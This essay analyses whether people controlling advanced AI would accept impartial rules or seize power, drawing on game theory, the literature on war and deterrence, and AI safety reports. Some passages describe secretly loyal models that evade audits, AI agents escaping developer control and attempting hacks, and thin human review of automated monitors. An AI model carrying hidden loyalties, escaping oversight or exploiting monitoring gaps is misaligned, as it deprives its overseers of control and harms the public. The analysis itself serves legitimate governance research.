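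Surveillance would make it harder for the remaining opponents to organise. Forethought points out that governments rarely use many of their legal powers because they lack the staff, and cheap AI labour would let them watch more people and prosecute opponents selectively. Plotters are especially vulnerable because they have to recruit one another. If a plot requires 20 risky conversations and the authorities have a 5% chance of detecting each one, the plot has about a 36% chance of staying secret. If AI raised the chance of detecting each conversation to 30%, fewer than one such plot in a thousand would stay secret.

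AI could remove a controller's selfish reason to support impartial rules without making the controller completely safe. In the earlier example of the independent court, a controller with a 30% chance of falling voted for the court, while one with a chance below about 14% voted against it. Suppose that 20 of those 30 percentage points come from colleagues, officials and soldiers who might turn on the controller, and the other 10 from rival companies and states. If AI removed the internal threat, the controller's expected welfare would be 90 without the court and 87 with it. The controller would then vote against the court, despite still having a 10% chance of losing everything.

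### Ruling after death

Even a ruler whom nobody can overthrow will eventually die, and can't be sure that successors will pursue the same aims. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AI could remove much of this uncertainty too. They assume *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

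The argument starts with a detailed record of what the ruler wanted. An AI system could discuss many difficult cases with the ruler and learn how to settle new ones, whereas a written constitution leaves gaps that later judges have to fill. Storing copies in many places and correcting small errors automatically would keep this record intact for a very long time. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* compares the result to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American Constitution means and treating their answer as final.

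AI systems would then run an institution that pursued these aims. The systems' aims might drift as they learned, so the institution could consult a fresh copy of the original system before important decisions, or have many slightly different copies vote. It would also have to fend off rivals, which Finnveden and his co-authors think it could do if it was already dominant, because it would have the resources to watch everybody else closely enough to stop them from building a competing power. They conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years and perhaps trillions.

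Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make this possible, but they do not claim that it is likely. It depends on solving the *alignment problem*, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. The version they are most confident about also begins with most of the world's military and economic powers agreeing to set up the institution, far more support than a single ruler would usually have.

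Preventing death might also matter less to rulers than preventing a coup. Forethought cites an estimate by the researcher Anders Sandberg that the average dictator would rule for only four more years if people did not age, which suggests that most dictators lose power for other reasons. But it also cites Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China.

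The same technology could protect a compromise. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that rivals could jointly design AI systems to represent their shared interests, then give those systems the military power to enforce the agreement. In the court example, this would raise the chance that the court still existed when a controller who had lost power needed it. Lock-in therefore weakens the natural veil if one ruler achieves it alone, but could strengthen it if several controllers who are unsure of their future positions build the institution together.

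### What rulers would still not know

The people who control advanced AI will write many of the rules before anyone has a loyal robot army, and until then they may be less secure than rulers are today. Forethought itself argues that even powerful leaders should want protection against AI-enabled coups, because they do not know who will be in a position to carry one out. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say AI could also speed up the technological and social changes behind wars and shifts of power, so a single year might bring a great deal of turmoil. They expect decision-makers to respond by seeking stability. A frightened ruler might seek it through a shared set of rules, or through loyal machines.

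How long this period lasts depends on how quickly AI replaces people, and AI companies are furthest along in replacing them. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that AI writes more than 90% of the new code that Anthropic adopts. AI led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. People still choose the overall direction and approve the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model. But companies expect AI to be able to develop its successors without human involvement by 2027 or 2028.

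Armies and governments seem to depend on people much more than companies do. In April 2025, Forethought reported that armies designed their AI systems to follow instructions and left human operators responsible for obeying the law. The systems were not yet autonomous or widespread enough for a hacker to stage a coup with them. Davidson told AXRP that summer that American soldiers strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to do the same. He added that President Trump had already met friction from the military when he wanted its help to deter protests. For civil services, Davidson and his co-authors describe scenarios of mass replacement but give no actual cases. This evidence is older than the evidence about companies, but it suggests that heads of state still have to worry about disobedience.

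A ruler who replaces people with AI also has to worry about whether the AI will obey. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term. A state can jail a disloyal official and frighten others into obeying, but it cannot meaningfully jail an AI agent or frighten it, because the agent has no feelings. AI would also leave the state with more unemployed and angry citizens. The first problem is more serious, because the ruler would have to rely almost entirely on training to make the AI obey. Unemployed citizens may have more reason to rebel, but they would have less power to do so if the state no longer needed their work and AI ran the police.

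Experiments suggest that developers can train loyalty into AI but cannot fully depend on it. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* cites two studies in which secret loyalties worked as their designers intended, without affecting other behaviour. In another experiment, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models unexpectedly began to endorse violence and the enslavement of humans. Training a model to favour a particular dictator might similarly lead it to praise dictatorship openly. The loyalty would also have to survive any later training by people who did not know about it.

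Experience inside AI companies gives rulers further reason for doubt. Pistillo and colleagues note that no company has found a reliable way to align its models, and that AI agents at all the leading companies escaped their developers' control in limited ways during 2026. Some agents tried to hack government websites and other companies.

However, doubts about whether AI systems will keep obeying do not necessarily give the controller a reason to support impartial rules. In the earlier example, AI removed the 20-percentage-point danger from colleagues, officials and soldiers. If it also adds a 20-point danger that the AI systems will stop obeying anyone, the controller again has a 30% chance of falling, but the court offers no protection against systems that ignore it. Expected welfare is 70 without the court and 69 with it, so the controller still votes against the court.

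Secret loyalties are different, because another person is behind them. A president with a robot army could never be certain that it did not secretly obey an executive at the company that built it. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues report that it is already possible to train openly available models to have secret loyalties that escape audits based only on the models' answers. They also mention a widely used model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is far from a coup, but the risk of secret loyalties gives heads of state a selfish reason to demand independent inspection of how companies train their models. Executives, who are best placed to plant such loyalties, have less reason to want it.

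A government could also use models from several companies to check one another, since a plotter is unlikely to have corrupted all of them. That defence works only while the companies are about equally capable. According to *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, it is more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead.

Several rulers may acquire loyal AI at about the same time. Each would be safer from their own officials and citizens, but not from the other rulers. Automated armies could even make rivals more dangerous. A cyberattack could give an enemy control of an automated army's weapons, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes, whereas no enemy can take over a whole human army that way. The rulers would still have reason to make agreements with one another, but they would no longer need to offer much to their own citizens, who could neither threaten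 them nor withhold anything they needed.

Access to the most powerful AI has been partly shared. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic withheld it from general release but gave access to some organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could strengthen their own defences. This spread the capability beyond a single company, but Anthropic chose who received it.

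### Which uncertainties would go first

The first change would probably be inside AI companies. Executives have depended on researchers who could resign, refuse orders or warn the public, but AI is now taking over both the researchers' work and the job of checking it. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity each week, and that people review about 50 of them. An executive who wanted to misuse the company's AI would therefore have fewer employees to persuade or deceive. But with so few people checking, the executive might not notice if the AI systems were pursuing aims of their own.

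Rulers' doubts about plotters and disobedient officials could disappear next, because surveillance and most office work require only computers. Replacing soldiers would take longer, since it requires large numbers of capable robots and an army willing to rely on them. Taxpayers would keep some leverage until AI produced a large share of national income. Uncertainty about what happens after a ruler's death would probably be among the last to disappear, because removing it requires AI that stays loyal when nobody is left to correct it. Uncertainty about rivals could last as long as more than one group has advanced AI.

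This order affects which rules controllers have a selfish reason to accept, and for how long. The head of an AI company could stop depending on employees while the government still had human police and soldiers who could arrest them or seize the company. They would still want courts that restrain the government, but would have little selfish reason to protect whistleblowers or let staff veto dangerous orders. If companies automate their research by 2027 or 2028, as they expect, the selfish reason to accept rules that protect employees would be the first to disappear.

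## The case that uncertainty leads controllers to seize power first

Controllers who fear losing power can accept rules that would protect them if they lost it, or they can remove the people who might take it from them. Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that people with no common authority over them have good reason to do the second. Because they distrust one another, their best protection is "anticipation", which means mastering others by force or trickery until nobody left is strong enough to threaten them. Even people who would be content with modest power have to do this, he thought, because some of their neighbours enjoy conquest.

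Real controllers can act before a vote on the rules, a possibility the argument for the natural veil leaves out when it treats uncertain people as voters choosing among rules. In the earlier example of six controllers, an executive who expects to lose a boardroom fight next month has a reason to vote for the independent court. But the same executive may still have full access to the AI system tonight, and could use it to seize power preemptively by locking out the other five.

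### Two rivals who would both rather share

The resource-sharing model shows how two rivals could end up fighting even though both prefer to share. Suppose that each side gets 5,000 units if both hold back. If only one strikes, it wins with a probability of 80%. If both strike, each wins half the time. The winner takes 10,000 units and the loser keeps 1. With logarithmic value, the expected values for one side are:

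| | Rival holds back | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| Strike | 3.2 | 2.0 |

Each side does better by matching what it expects its rival to do, whether that is holding back or attacking. Mutual restraint and mutual attack are therefore both *equilibria*, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. Mutual restraint gives each side 5,000 units, while mutual attack gives each a gamble worth only 100.

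A side that is unsure what its rival will do can make two mistakes. Striking a peaceful rival lowers its payoff by 0.5 (from 3.7 to 3.2), and holding back against an attacker lowers it by 1.2 (from 2.0 to 0.8). Striking is therefore the better choice once the probability of an attack exceeds about 29%, or 0.5 / (0.5 + 1.2). A controller who is 70% sure that a rival is peaceful should attack.

If its rival is certain to hold back, a side gains by striking only when its chance of success is above 92.5% with logarithmic value, 70% with square-root value or 50% with proportional value. These are the same thresholds above which a favourite would refuse an even split. A side with an 80% chance of success should strike whatever it expects the other to do, unless it values resources logarithmically. With square-root value, both sides then strike, and each gets a gamble worth about 2,550 units when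 it could have had 5,000. Restraint is probably less stable than the table suggests, because the square root may describe ambitious controllers better than the logarithm does.

### Whether fear feeds on itself

The economist Thomas Schelling studied this problem during the Cold War. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because the other might, or because the other might expect to be shot.

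In Schelling's model, two players can each suspect that the other might attack and still keep the peace. Each player has a known chance of attacking by mistake or out of irrationality. Peace is worth 1 to each player, a simultaneous attack 0, and a lone attack 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim. If the chance is 20% for each player, both still choose to hold back. If one player's chance rises above 50%, both attack at once. Below that level, worrying about what the other player expects adds nothing to the danger, so players who know the odds have no reason to attack out of fear of each other.

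Fear does feed on itself in some of Schelling's other cases. Frightened people may shoot without calculating. A committee may become more likely to vote for an attack as its members grow more worried. A more sensitive warning system misses fewer real attacks but raises more false alarms, any of which could lead even a rational government to attack. When both sides make their systems more sensitive, each becomes more dangerous to the other. An AI company that feared a government takeover might similarly program its systems to lock officials out at the first sign of a raid. Officials who knew this would have a reason to raid the company sooner.

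The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), doubts that two states would fight if each wanted to attack only when it expected an attack, since they could talk to each other. He takes more seriously the case of two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who prefer peace to a gunfight. Talking doesn't help them because neither can believe the other's promise. The prospect of future dealings doesn't help either, because a dead gunslinger cannot retaliate.

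Fearon gives a condition under which no peaceful division can hold between states that are neutral about risk. Let p₁ be a state's chance of winning if it attacks first, p₂ its chance if it is the one attacked, and c₁ and c₂ the two sides' costs of fighting, as shares of what is at stake. Peace fails if

p₁ − p₂ > c₁ + c₂

In the example above, p₁ is 80% and p₂ is 20%, so peace is possible only if a fight would do the two sides combined damage worth at least 60% of the prize. A war between nuclear powers could easily do that much damage, but a coup inside an AI company, carried out by changing some passwords, would do almost none.

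Fearon thinks that wars caused only by the advantage of striking first are rare. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in that advantage, yet they had been at peace for years with the same weapons. He concludes that the advantage usually makes other disputes harder to settle. This history is less reassuring for advanced AI, because its controllers would face new capabilities without years of evidence that rivals can have them and remain at peace.

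### Striking before a decline

People may also strike because they expect to be weaker later, even if they do not expect an attack. Suppose a controller has a 60% chance of winning a fight today, but a rival's progress will cut this to 20% by next year. With logarithmic value, fighting today is worth as much to the controller as a guaranteed 251 units. If the two sides have not settled by next year, the rival will need to offer only about 6 units for the controller to prefer surrender to fighting. Both sides would prefer a lasting equal split, but unless something can hold the rival to that split once it is stronger, the controller should fight now.

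In Fearon's account of preventive war, a weakening state fears the peace it will have to accept later, and it may attack even when both sides agree exactly on the odds and understand each other's aims. In 1914, some German leaders were willing to risk a general war because they expected the Russian army to keep growing. Fearon doubts that this motive alone caused the war, but thinks it made them more willing to take the risk. He adds that a rising state may gain by giving up some of its new strength, if this removes the reason to attack it.

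*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the argument to superintelligence. It estimates a more than 50% chance that a country developing superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Other countries could not then hold it to its earlier promises, so rivals might rationally go to war to stop the project.

The same motive could appear within a country as AI replaces the people whom rulers depend on. A general whose soldiers will be replaced by robots in three years has more power now than they will ever have again. So does a research director whose team is about to be automated. If they distrust the people who will control the machines, they have a reason to act while others still need them. Rulers would eventually be secure once they no longer depended on such people, but the years before that could be more dangerous.

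### When it is safer not to know one's position

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, found that better information can do harm in a race to build AI, so it may not be the remedy even if uncertainty makes people strike. Their model is about cutting corners on safety, though, which is a milder way of getting ahead than attacking a rival.

Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

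With two teams, e of 1 and µ of 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capability, including its own, because both choose full safety. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each knows both capabilities. A team that knows nothing has an even chance of winning anyway, so cutting corners could spoil a victory it would have had. A team that knows it is weak is less likely to win, so it risks less by cutting corners. Two teams that know they are nearly level each have a strong reason to cut a little more than the other.

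Complete ignorance is always the safest condition in the model, but it can be more dangerous for each team to know only its own capability than for both to know everything. With enmity of 0.5 and µ of 1, the risk is 56% in the first case and 42% in the second. In 2013, Armstrong and his co-authors thought real teams were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approach would work. Companies that can compare working AI models know much more about their position.

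Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. In their version, a state with score k₁ beats one with score k₂ with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the constant, about 2.718, and m measures how decisive a lead is. When m is 0, the race is a coin toss. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the model becomes the earlier one. In the paper's main illustration, capabilities run from 0 to 1.44, and public knowledge of them is riskier than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. When m is 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time and a lead of 0.5 about 95%. If luck matters more than this, publishing everyone's capabilities makes the race safer, because states that learn they are far apart compete less and those that learn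 they are close gain little by cutting corners.

The historical evidence for the model is mixed. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev falsely boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the United States, believing it was behind, hurried to build its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues see this as a case of private information making a race more dangerous. But by 1961 the Americans had learned that they had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, so fear of being behind cannot explain why they went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965.

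In these models, a state that learns it is far behind can only race harder or give up. If it could also attack the leader, information that might otherwise calm the race could give it a motive for preventive war.

People seem to respond strongly to the prospect of falling behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs but added to a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version. The researchers concluded that unsafe choices arose from early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, and that attitudes to risk alone could not explain them. Participants bore the whole risk of their own choices, whereas controllers of AI would impose much of theirs on outsiders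 and so have less reason for caution.

### Threats of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states could restrain one another by threatening sabotage. It calls this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI would expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded, by cyberattack if possible and by bombing data centres if necessary. Hendrycks and his co-authors think states will end up in this position by default, and want them to make it more stable by setting out the steps of escalation and being more open about their projects.

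A country that suffers a nuclear attack can still destroy the attacker, so each side is safer if it waits. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the loser of a race to artificial general intelligence would have no such second strike, because the winner would dominate in every domain. If so, waiting would bring no safety. MAIM is meant to replace this missing deterrent by having rivals retaliate before anyone wins the race, while they still can.

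However, sabotage is a much weaker punishment than nuclear retaliation. In the resource-sharing model, suppose that each side keeps 10 units, with a value of 1, as long as nobody builds superintelligence. If a failed bid meant ruin, a bid would be worthwhile only if its chance of success were above 25%, so rivals would have to stop at least three in four to deter bids. But if sabotage only wrecks the project and leaves the country with roughly its original 10 units, almost any chance of success justifies another attempt.

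*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* objects that an enormous prize would tempt states to act first despite threats of sabotage. The model supports this if restraint means nobody gets the prize. In that case, raising the prize from 10,000 units to 10 million lowers the chance of success needed to justify a bid from 25% to 14%, even when failure means ruin. If restraint means sharing the prize equally, the same increase raises the required chance from 92.5% to about 96%. Threats of sabotage would therefore work better alongside an agreement to share what AI produces.

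States also have to know when to carry out the threat. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than the proposal assumes. Satellites can show the size of a data centre but not which algorithms run inside it, though a well-placed spy might find out. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that there must be a level of progress that rivals can detect while they still have time to stop the project from reaching superintelligence. If they can't identify that level, they may attack a harmless project or wait too long.

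The threat of sabotage could also become less stable over time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports deterrence as an alternative to racing, but warns that it could lead to military escalation and would probably only slow AI down. If companies secured their projects against hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only threat left. A state that could quietly disable a rival's data centre today, but would need missiles in six months, has a strong reason to act now. Threats of sabotage promote stability only if a state can wait to act, which requires that its ability to interfere will last.

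*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the critics also published by AI Frontiers, argues that the prospect of superintelligence would tempt states to sabotage one another whether or not anyone adopted MAIM. It also argues that the right measures could turn that temptation into deterrence. The first claim is convincing, because states can have a motive for preventive war without adopting a doctrine. The second claim is less convincing, because the measures would have to keep every side's projects visible and vulnerable. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted something similar when they limited their missile defences by treaty. But Forethought thinks mutual deterrence may be too fragile for AI, because a state could build up the decisive technologies in secret.

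### What separates restraint from seizure

The advantage of moving first matters a great deal. In the two-rival example with logarithmic value, the probability of an attack that justifies striking first changes as follows:

| Lone striker's chance of winning | Striking pays if the rival's chance of striking exceeds |
|---|---|
| 60% | 76% |
| 70% | 53% |
| 80% | 29% |
| 90% | 6% |

Modestly reducing the advantage of surprise can therefore keep the peace between people who distrust each other. Schelling compares such rivals to business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it, because otherwise the two can't do business. For AI controllers, the padlocks might be separate keys that two people must use together before the system will carry out a dangerous order.

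States could also weaken their own ability to strike first. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses systems that would automatically lock or degrade a state's weapons, AI or financial infrastructure if it attacked first. But it may be hard for a computer to determine who started a fight, and a state could train new AI without the restriction. Limiting where a weapon can operate is easier, since the weapon only has to detect its own location.

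Visibility helps most when it exposes preparations for a seizure. If the other five controllers receive an alert whenever someone tries to change who can access the system, a lone plotter loses much of the advantage of surprise. A running comparison of who is ahead is more dangerous, because the weaker side can see from it that it must act soon. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing promotes secrecy, which suggests that it encourages developers to hide both kinds of information.

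Protecting losers can encourage the attacks it is meant to prevent. If every loser keeps 1,000 of the 10,000 units, including someone who attacks and fails, a lone strike with an 80% chance of success has a value of 3.76, compared with 3.70 for sharing. Striking is then the better choice whatever the rival does, because failure does less harm to the attacker. If the protection covers only those who held back, holding back is the better choice whatever the rival does, because a lone strike is worth only 3.16, and someone who holds back against an attacker can expect 3.2 instead of the 2.0 they would get by fighting back.

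A guaranteed minimum for defeated controllers should therefore exclude anyone who tried to seize power. The guarantee must also hold if the person it restrains attacks. Wealth held abroad, or a military force the attacker does not command, would protect a defeated controller better than a promise from the attacker.

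## The case that bargains break once the winner is known

Two contenders might agree to share the gains from an AI race, but once one of them wins, it can keep everything, and the loser has nothing left to threaten it with. Both can foresee this difficulty, called the commitment problem, so they may never make the agreement.

In the earlier example of the independent court, a controller with a 30% chance of falling gains from the court only if the court has at least a 39% chance of still existing when they need it. A controller who expects the winner to abolish the court should vote against it, however much they fear falling.

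Companies that distrust each other can sign a contract that a court will enforce if either backs out. The economist Daron Acemoglu argued in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) that rulers have no such court above them. A dictator and the citizens could often both gain if the dictator freed the economy and the citizens handed over part of the extra wealth. But a dictator who keeps power can go back to plundering after the citizens pay, and one who gives up power can no longer make them pay. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which awarded Acemoglu and two colleagues that year's economics prize, says that this problem often keeps inefficient institutions in place.

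Laboratory evidence also supports this. *The Political Coase Theorem* reports an experiment in which groups did better when players had more ways to commit themselves, even if using them required some players to give up political power.

### How a shift in power undoes a bargain

Most formal theories of war attribute it to uncertainty, which leads each side to misjudge how strong or determined the other is. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, the political scientist Robert Powell (2006) objects that some wars start after this uncertainty is resolved. Britain, for example, made concessions to Hitler in the 1930s while it was unsure what he wanted, and went to war once it was fairly confident it knew.

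An expected shift in power can cause war, as in Fearon's account of preventive war, and Powell works out how large that shift must be. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, and a war would destroy 20 of them and give the rest to the winner. A has a 30% chance of winning today but will have a 70% chance next year. By fighting now, B can expect 70% of 80 units, or 56. If B waits, A will be able to demand at least 56 units, leaving B with no more than 44. B therefore attacks, although a lasting split of 60 for B and 40 for A would have been better for both. A would promise B the 60 units, but B knows that A will want to renegotiate next year.

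The general condition for a breakdown is

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

Here B is the total value to be divided from now on, M₁ and M₂ are what each side could secure by force, t is the present period, and δ is how much a unit received next period is worth today. The left side measures how much stronger the first party is about to become, and the right side is the surplus from a deal. If both sides are patient enough to ignore the one-year delay, A's gain in strength in the example is worth 32 units (56 less 24) and the surplus is 20. If A's chance of winning rose only to 50%, the gain would be worth 16 units and the peace would hold.

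This is worrying because a race to transformative AI could shift power further and faster than anything in Powell's examples. A slow shift is less dangerous, since the declining side can collect a good share for many years before it becomes weak.

Rivals may bargain over something that is itself a source of power. Powell's cases include Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967, where any concession would have left the side that made it less able to resist the next demand. This need not lead to war. If each concession changes the balance of power only slightly, the weaker side gives way a little at a time and nobody fights. The danger comes from a sudden jump in power. In one version of the model, where war destroys a fifth of the prize, war is certain only if the chance of winning jumps by at least 25 percentage points. A country that sold its rival a few more AI chips each year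 would be making gradual concessions, while giving the rival a copy of its best model could cause a jump.

A government may also break a bargain that suits its country. Suppose a ruling faction gets 80% of the country's wealth while in office and 20% out of office, and has an even chance of keeping office in peacetime. The country could get up to 64 of 100 units by negotiating. A war would destroy 10 units and the country would have a 60% chance of winning the rest, so it could expect only 54 by fighting. But if victory raised the faction's chance of keeping office to 90%, the faction could expect about 40 units from war and 32 from peace. Powell argues that this happens because the faction and its domestic rival cannot commit to a division of the country's wealth. A president who expects to lose the next election might break a sound AI agreement with a foreign rival if winning the race would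 keep the president in power.

### When a winner would keep its word

A winner who is not quite safe may have a strong selfish reason to share, because breaking the deal puts at risk everything the winner already has. Suppose that the winner can take all 10,000 units by breaking the deal, but falls to 1 unit if the attempt fails. With an even split and logarithmic value, keeping the deal is worth 3.7. If the chance of failure is f, breaking it is worth 4 × (1 − f), which is less than 3.7 once f exceeds 7.5%. The lowest chance of failure that deters the winner depends on its attitude to risk and on how much the deal already gives it:

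| Winner's share under the deal | Value rises with the logarithm | Value rises with the square root | Value rises in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5% | 30% | 50% |
| 80% | 2.4% | 11% | 20% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 5% | 10% |

A deal that favors the winner is therefore much easier to keep than an equal one. If the winner values its share logarithmically and thinks breaking the deal has a 5% chance of failing, it would break an even split but keep a deal that left it with 80%. This is another reason for contenders to ask for a guaranteed minimum instead of half of everything.

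The figures depend on failure being ruinous. If a winner tried to break an even split, failed, and still kept 1,000 units, deterring them would take a 30% chance of failure, even with logarithmic value. If failure merely restored the original split, nothing would deter them, since they could try again without losing anything. Fines, sanctions and bad publicity are therefore weak protection against someone who stands to gain the whole world.

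Even after a decisive victory, the winner could have a doubt of 5% or 10% because the loser might have hidden weapons, a third country might intervene, or the winner's own officers might refuse to attack people who had kept their side of the bargain. The winner's AI systems might also refuse, or turn out to be secretly loyal to somebody else. Most of these doubts shrink the more completely the winner relies on obedient machines. A victor who won with a broad coalition of soldiers, officials and engineers would be much less free to break promises than one who won with a few people and a loyal AI workforce.

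The deal also fails if the winner takes even one later opportunity to break it. If there is a 3% chance each year that the winner will come to feel safe enough to break it, the deal has about a 40% chance of lasting 30 years, which is barely enough for the controller who wanted the court to last.

### Handing over power itself

People whose promises nobody believes can make them credible by giving up the power to break them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) uses this idea to explain why rich elites in nineteenth-century Europe let poorer people vote, even though the new voters were likely to tax them.

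In their model, the poor can revolt only in years when conditions happen to favour them. In those years the rich can offer money, but everyone knows the payments will stop when the danger passes. The rich can instead extend the vote, after which the poor set the taxes themselves and no longer depend on anybody's promise.

Suppose, for illustration, that a poor household's income is worth 40 a year without transfers and 60 with them, that a revolution would give it the equivalent of 50 a year permanently, and that it values next year's income at 90% of this year's. If transfers arrive only in dangerous years, the household will prefer them to a revolution only if at least 44% of years are dangerous. If danger is rarer, transfers alone can't prevent a revolution indefinitely, and the rich must eventually share the vote. They may be able to delay, because the hope of getting the vote next time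 can also keep people from revolting. Acemoglu and Robinson have since corrected their proposition about exactly when the rich give way, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on the correction.

Oddly, the model implies that people who can often threaten their rulers may never get the vote, because the constant threat makes the rulers' promises believable. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, got a welfare state before it got real democracy. Britain and France had weaker labour movements but extended the vote.

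Their main evidence comes from Britain. Riots and unrest preceded the Reform Act of 1832, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament that he wanted reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution". After the Act, only about 813,000 of some 24 million people could vote. The Act of 1867 followed an economic slump and riots in Hyde Park, and raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. However, the economist Martin Osborne argues in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* (2024) that they misread Grey's statements and made other errors in presenting the evidence. The evidence from 1832 is therefore weaker than it looks, but the model's logic does not depend on it.

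The remedy itself can fail, as it did in France. The country introduced universal male suffrage in 1848 but took the vote away from 2.8 million men in 1850, and Louis Napoleon staged a coup in 1851. Acemoglu and Robinson's model assumes that nobody can take the vote back. In practice, new voters keep it only if they can organise to defend it, as they later did through parties and unions.

Controllers of AI could apply the same idea by giving up some of their ability to act alone. Promising citizens a share of AI profits resembles the temporary transfers, since payments can stop when the controllers no longer fear the citizens. Giving an independent body one of the two keys needed to run the system, or putting part of the computing power under another country's physical control, is closer to extending the vote. The controllers would need a reason to do so, and in the model that reason is fear.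 If advanced AI leaves soldiers, workers and voters unable to threaten the controllers, the controllers will have no reason to hand over anything, so outsiders would have to get their share of control while they still pose a threat.

### Devices for holding a winner to a deal

No higher authority enforces agreements between great powers, and a country that expects to dominate the others doesn't need to worry about its reputation. Forethought suggests several other ways to make agreements hold.

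One way to keep a bargain stable is for the rivals to grow at the same pace. Each side would watch the other and retaliate if the other grew too fast or grabbed extra resources. This can work if both sides can see each other's strength and care about the future, and if no single act of cheating can be decisive. Suppose each side receives 50 units a year. If cheating brings 70 for one year and retaliation then leaves the cheat with 30 a year, a side that values each year at least half as much as the year before has no reason to cheat. If cheating brings 100 a year for good, even a very patient side gains by cheating. The scheme therefore depends on preventing decisive breakthroughs, which is hard if a side can prepare them in secret.

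Keeping watch could also become too expensive. Powell points out that states may fight because deterring each other forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. If two sides split 100 units a year equally, each gets 50. If a war would destroy a fifth of everything and each side had an even chance of winning the rest, each could expect 40 units a year from fighting. Once arms and inspections cost each side more than 10 units a year, war would be the better choice for a side that did not mind risk.

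If the parties renegotiated in stages, through the time-limited deals described earlier, they would have to keep each agreement only until the next round of talks. This may help to avoid a war, but a side that kept getting weaker could still lose nearly everything over successive rounds.

A more novel option is for each side to install AI systems that bind their own owner. Such a system might automatically retaliate if the other side cheated, even when its owner would rather give in. Forethought compares this to the Soviet "Dead Hand", a system for launching nuclear missiles after the leadership had been killed, but thinks AI could match its response to the size of the offence. Or the system could damage its own country if that country broke the deal. It wouldn't have to be perfect, since a winner with logarithmic value would keep an even split if it thought the system had an 8% chance of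 ruining it for cheating.

But the other side has to believe in the system too. Forethought notes that a rival may struggle to verify what such a system would do, so the problem of observing weapons becomes one of observing software. False alarms are another danger. A device with a 1% chance of a false alarm each year has about a 40% chance of going off by mistake within 50 years. That risk is a good reason to prefer small, graduated penalties, but they do not deter a winner who can take everything.

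The rivals could instead rely on a jointly designed AI enforcer with its own military force, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also suggest. This would supply the outside authority that Acemoglu found missing. In the past, any world police strong enough to restrain a great power would have been the most valuable thing in the world to capture, but Forethought thinks that AI enforcers could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify. That would be hard to achieve while developers cannot yet reliably align AI. Each side would also have to trust that the other had not planted a secret loyalty in the enforcer, and a mistake in the design would leave both facing an army that neither controlled.

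Finally, the parties could merge some of their functions until neither could easily manage alone. The members of the European Union did this with trade, competition policy and, for many of them, currency, partly to make war between them unthinkable. Forethought also mentions a proposal by Goldstein and Salib that the major powers develop frontier AI jointly. But this dependence can end. Britain left the European Union, and a country that could copy the jointly built AI might then need its partner much less. The merger would last longer if it covered things that are hard to copy, such as chip factories and power stations, and if each side held parts that the other lacked.

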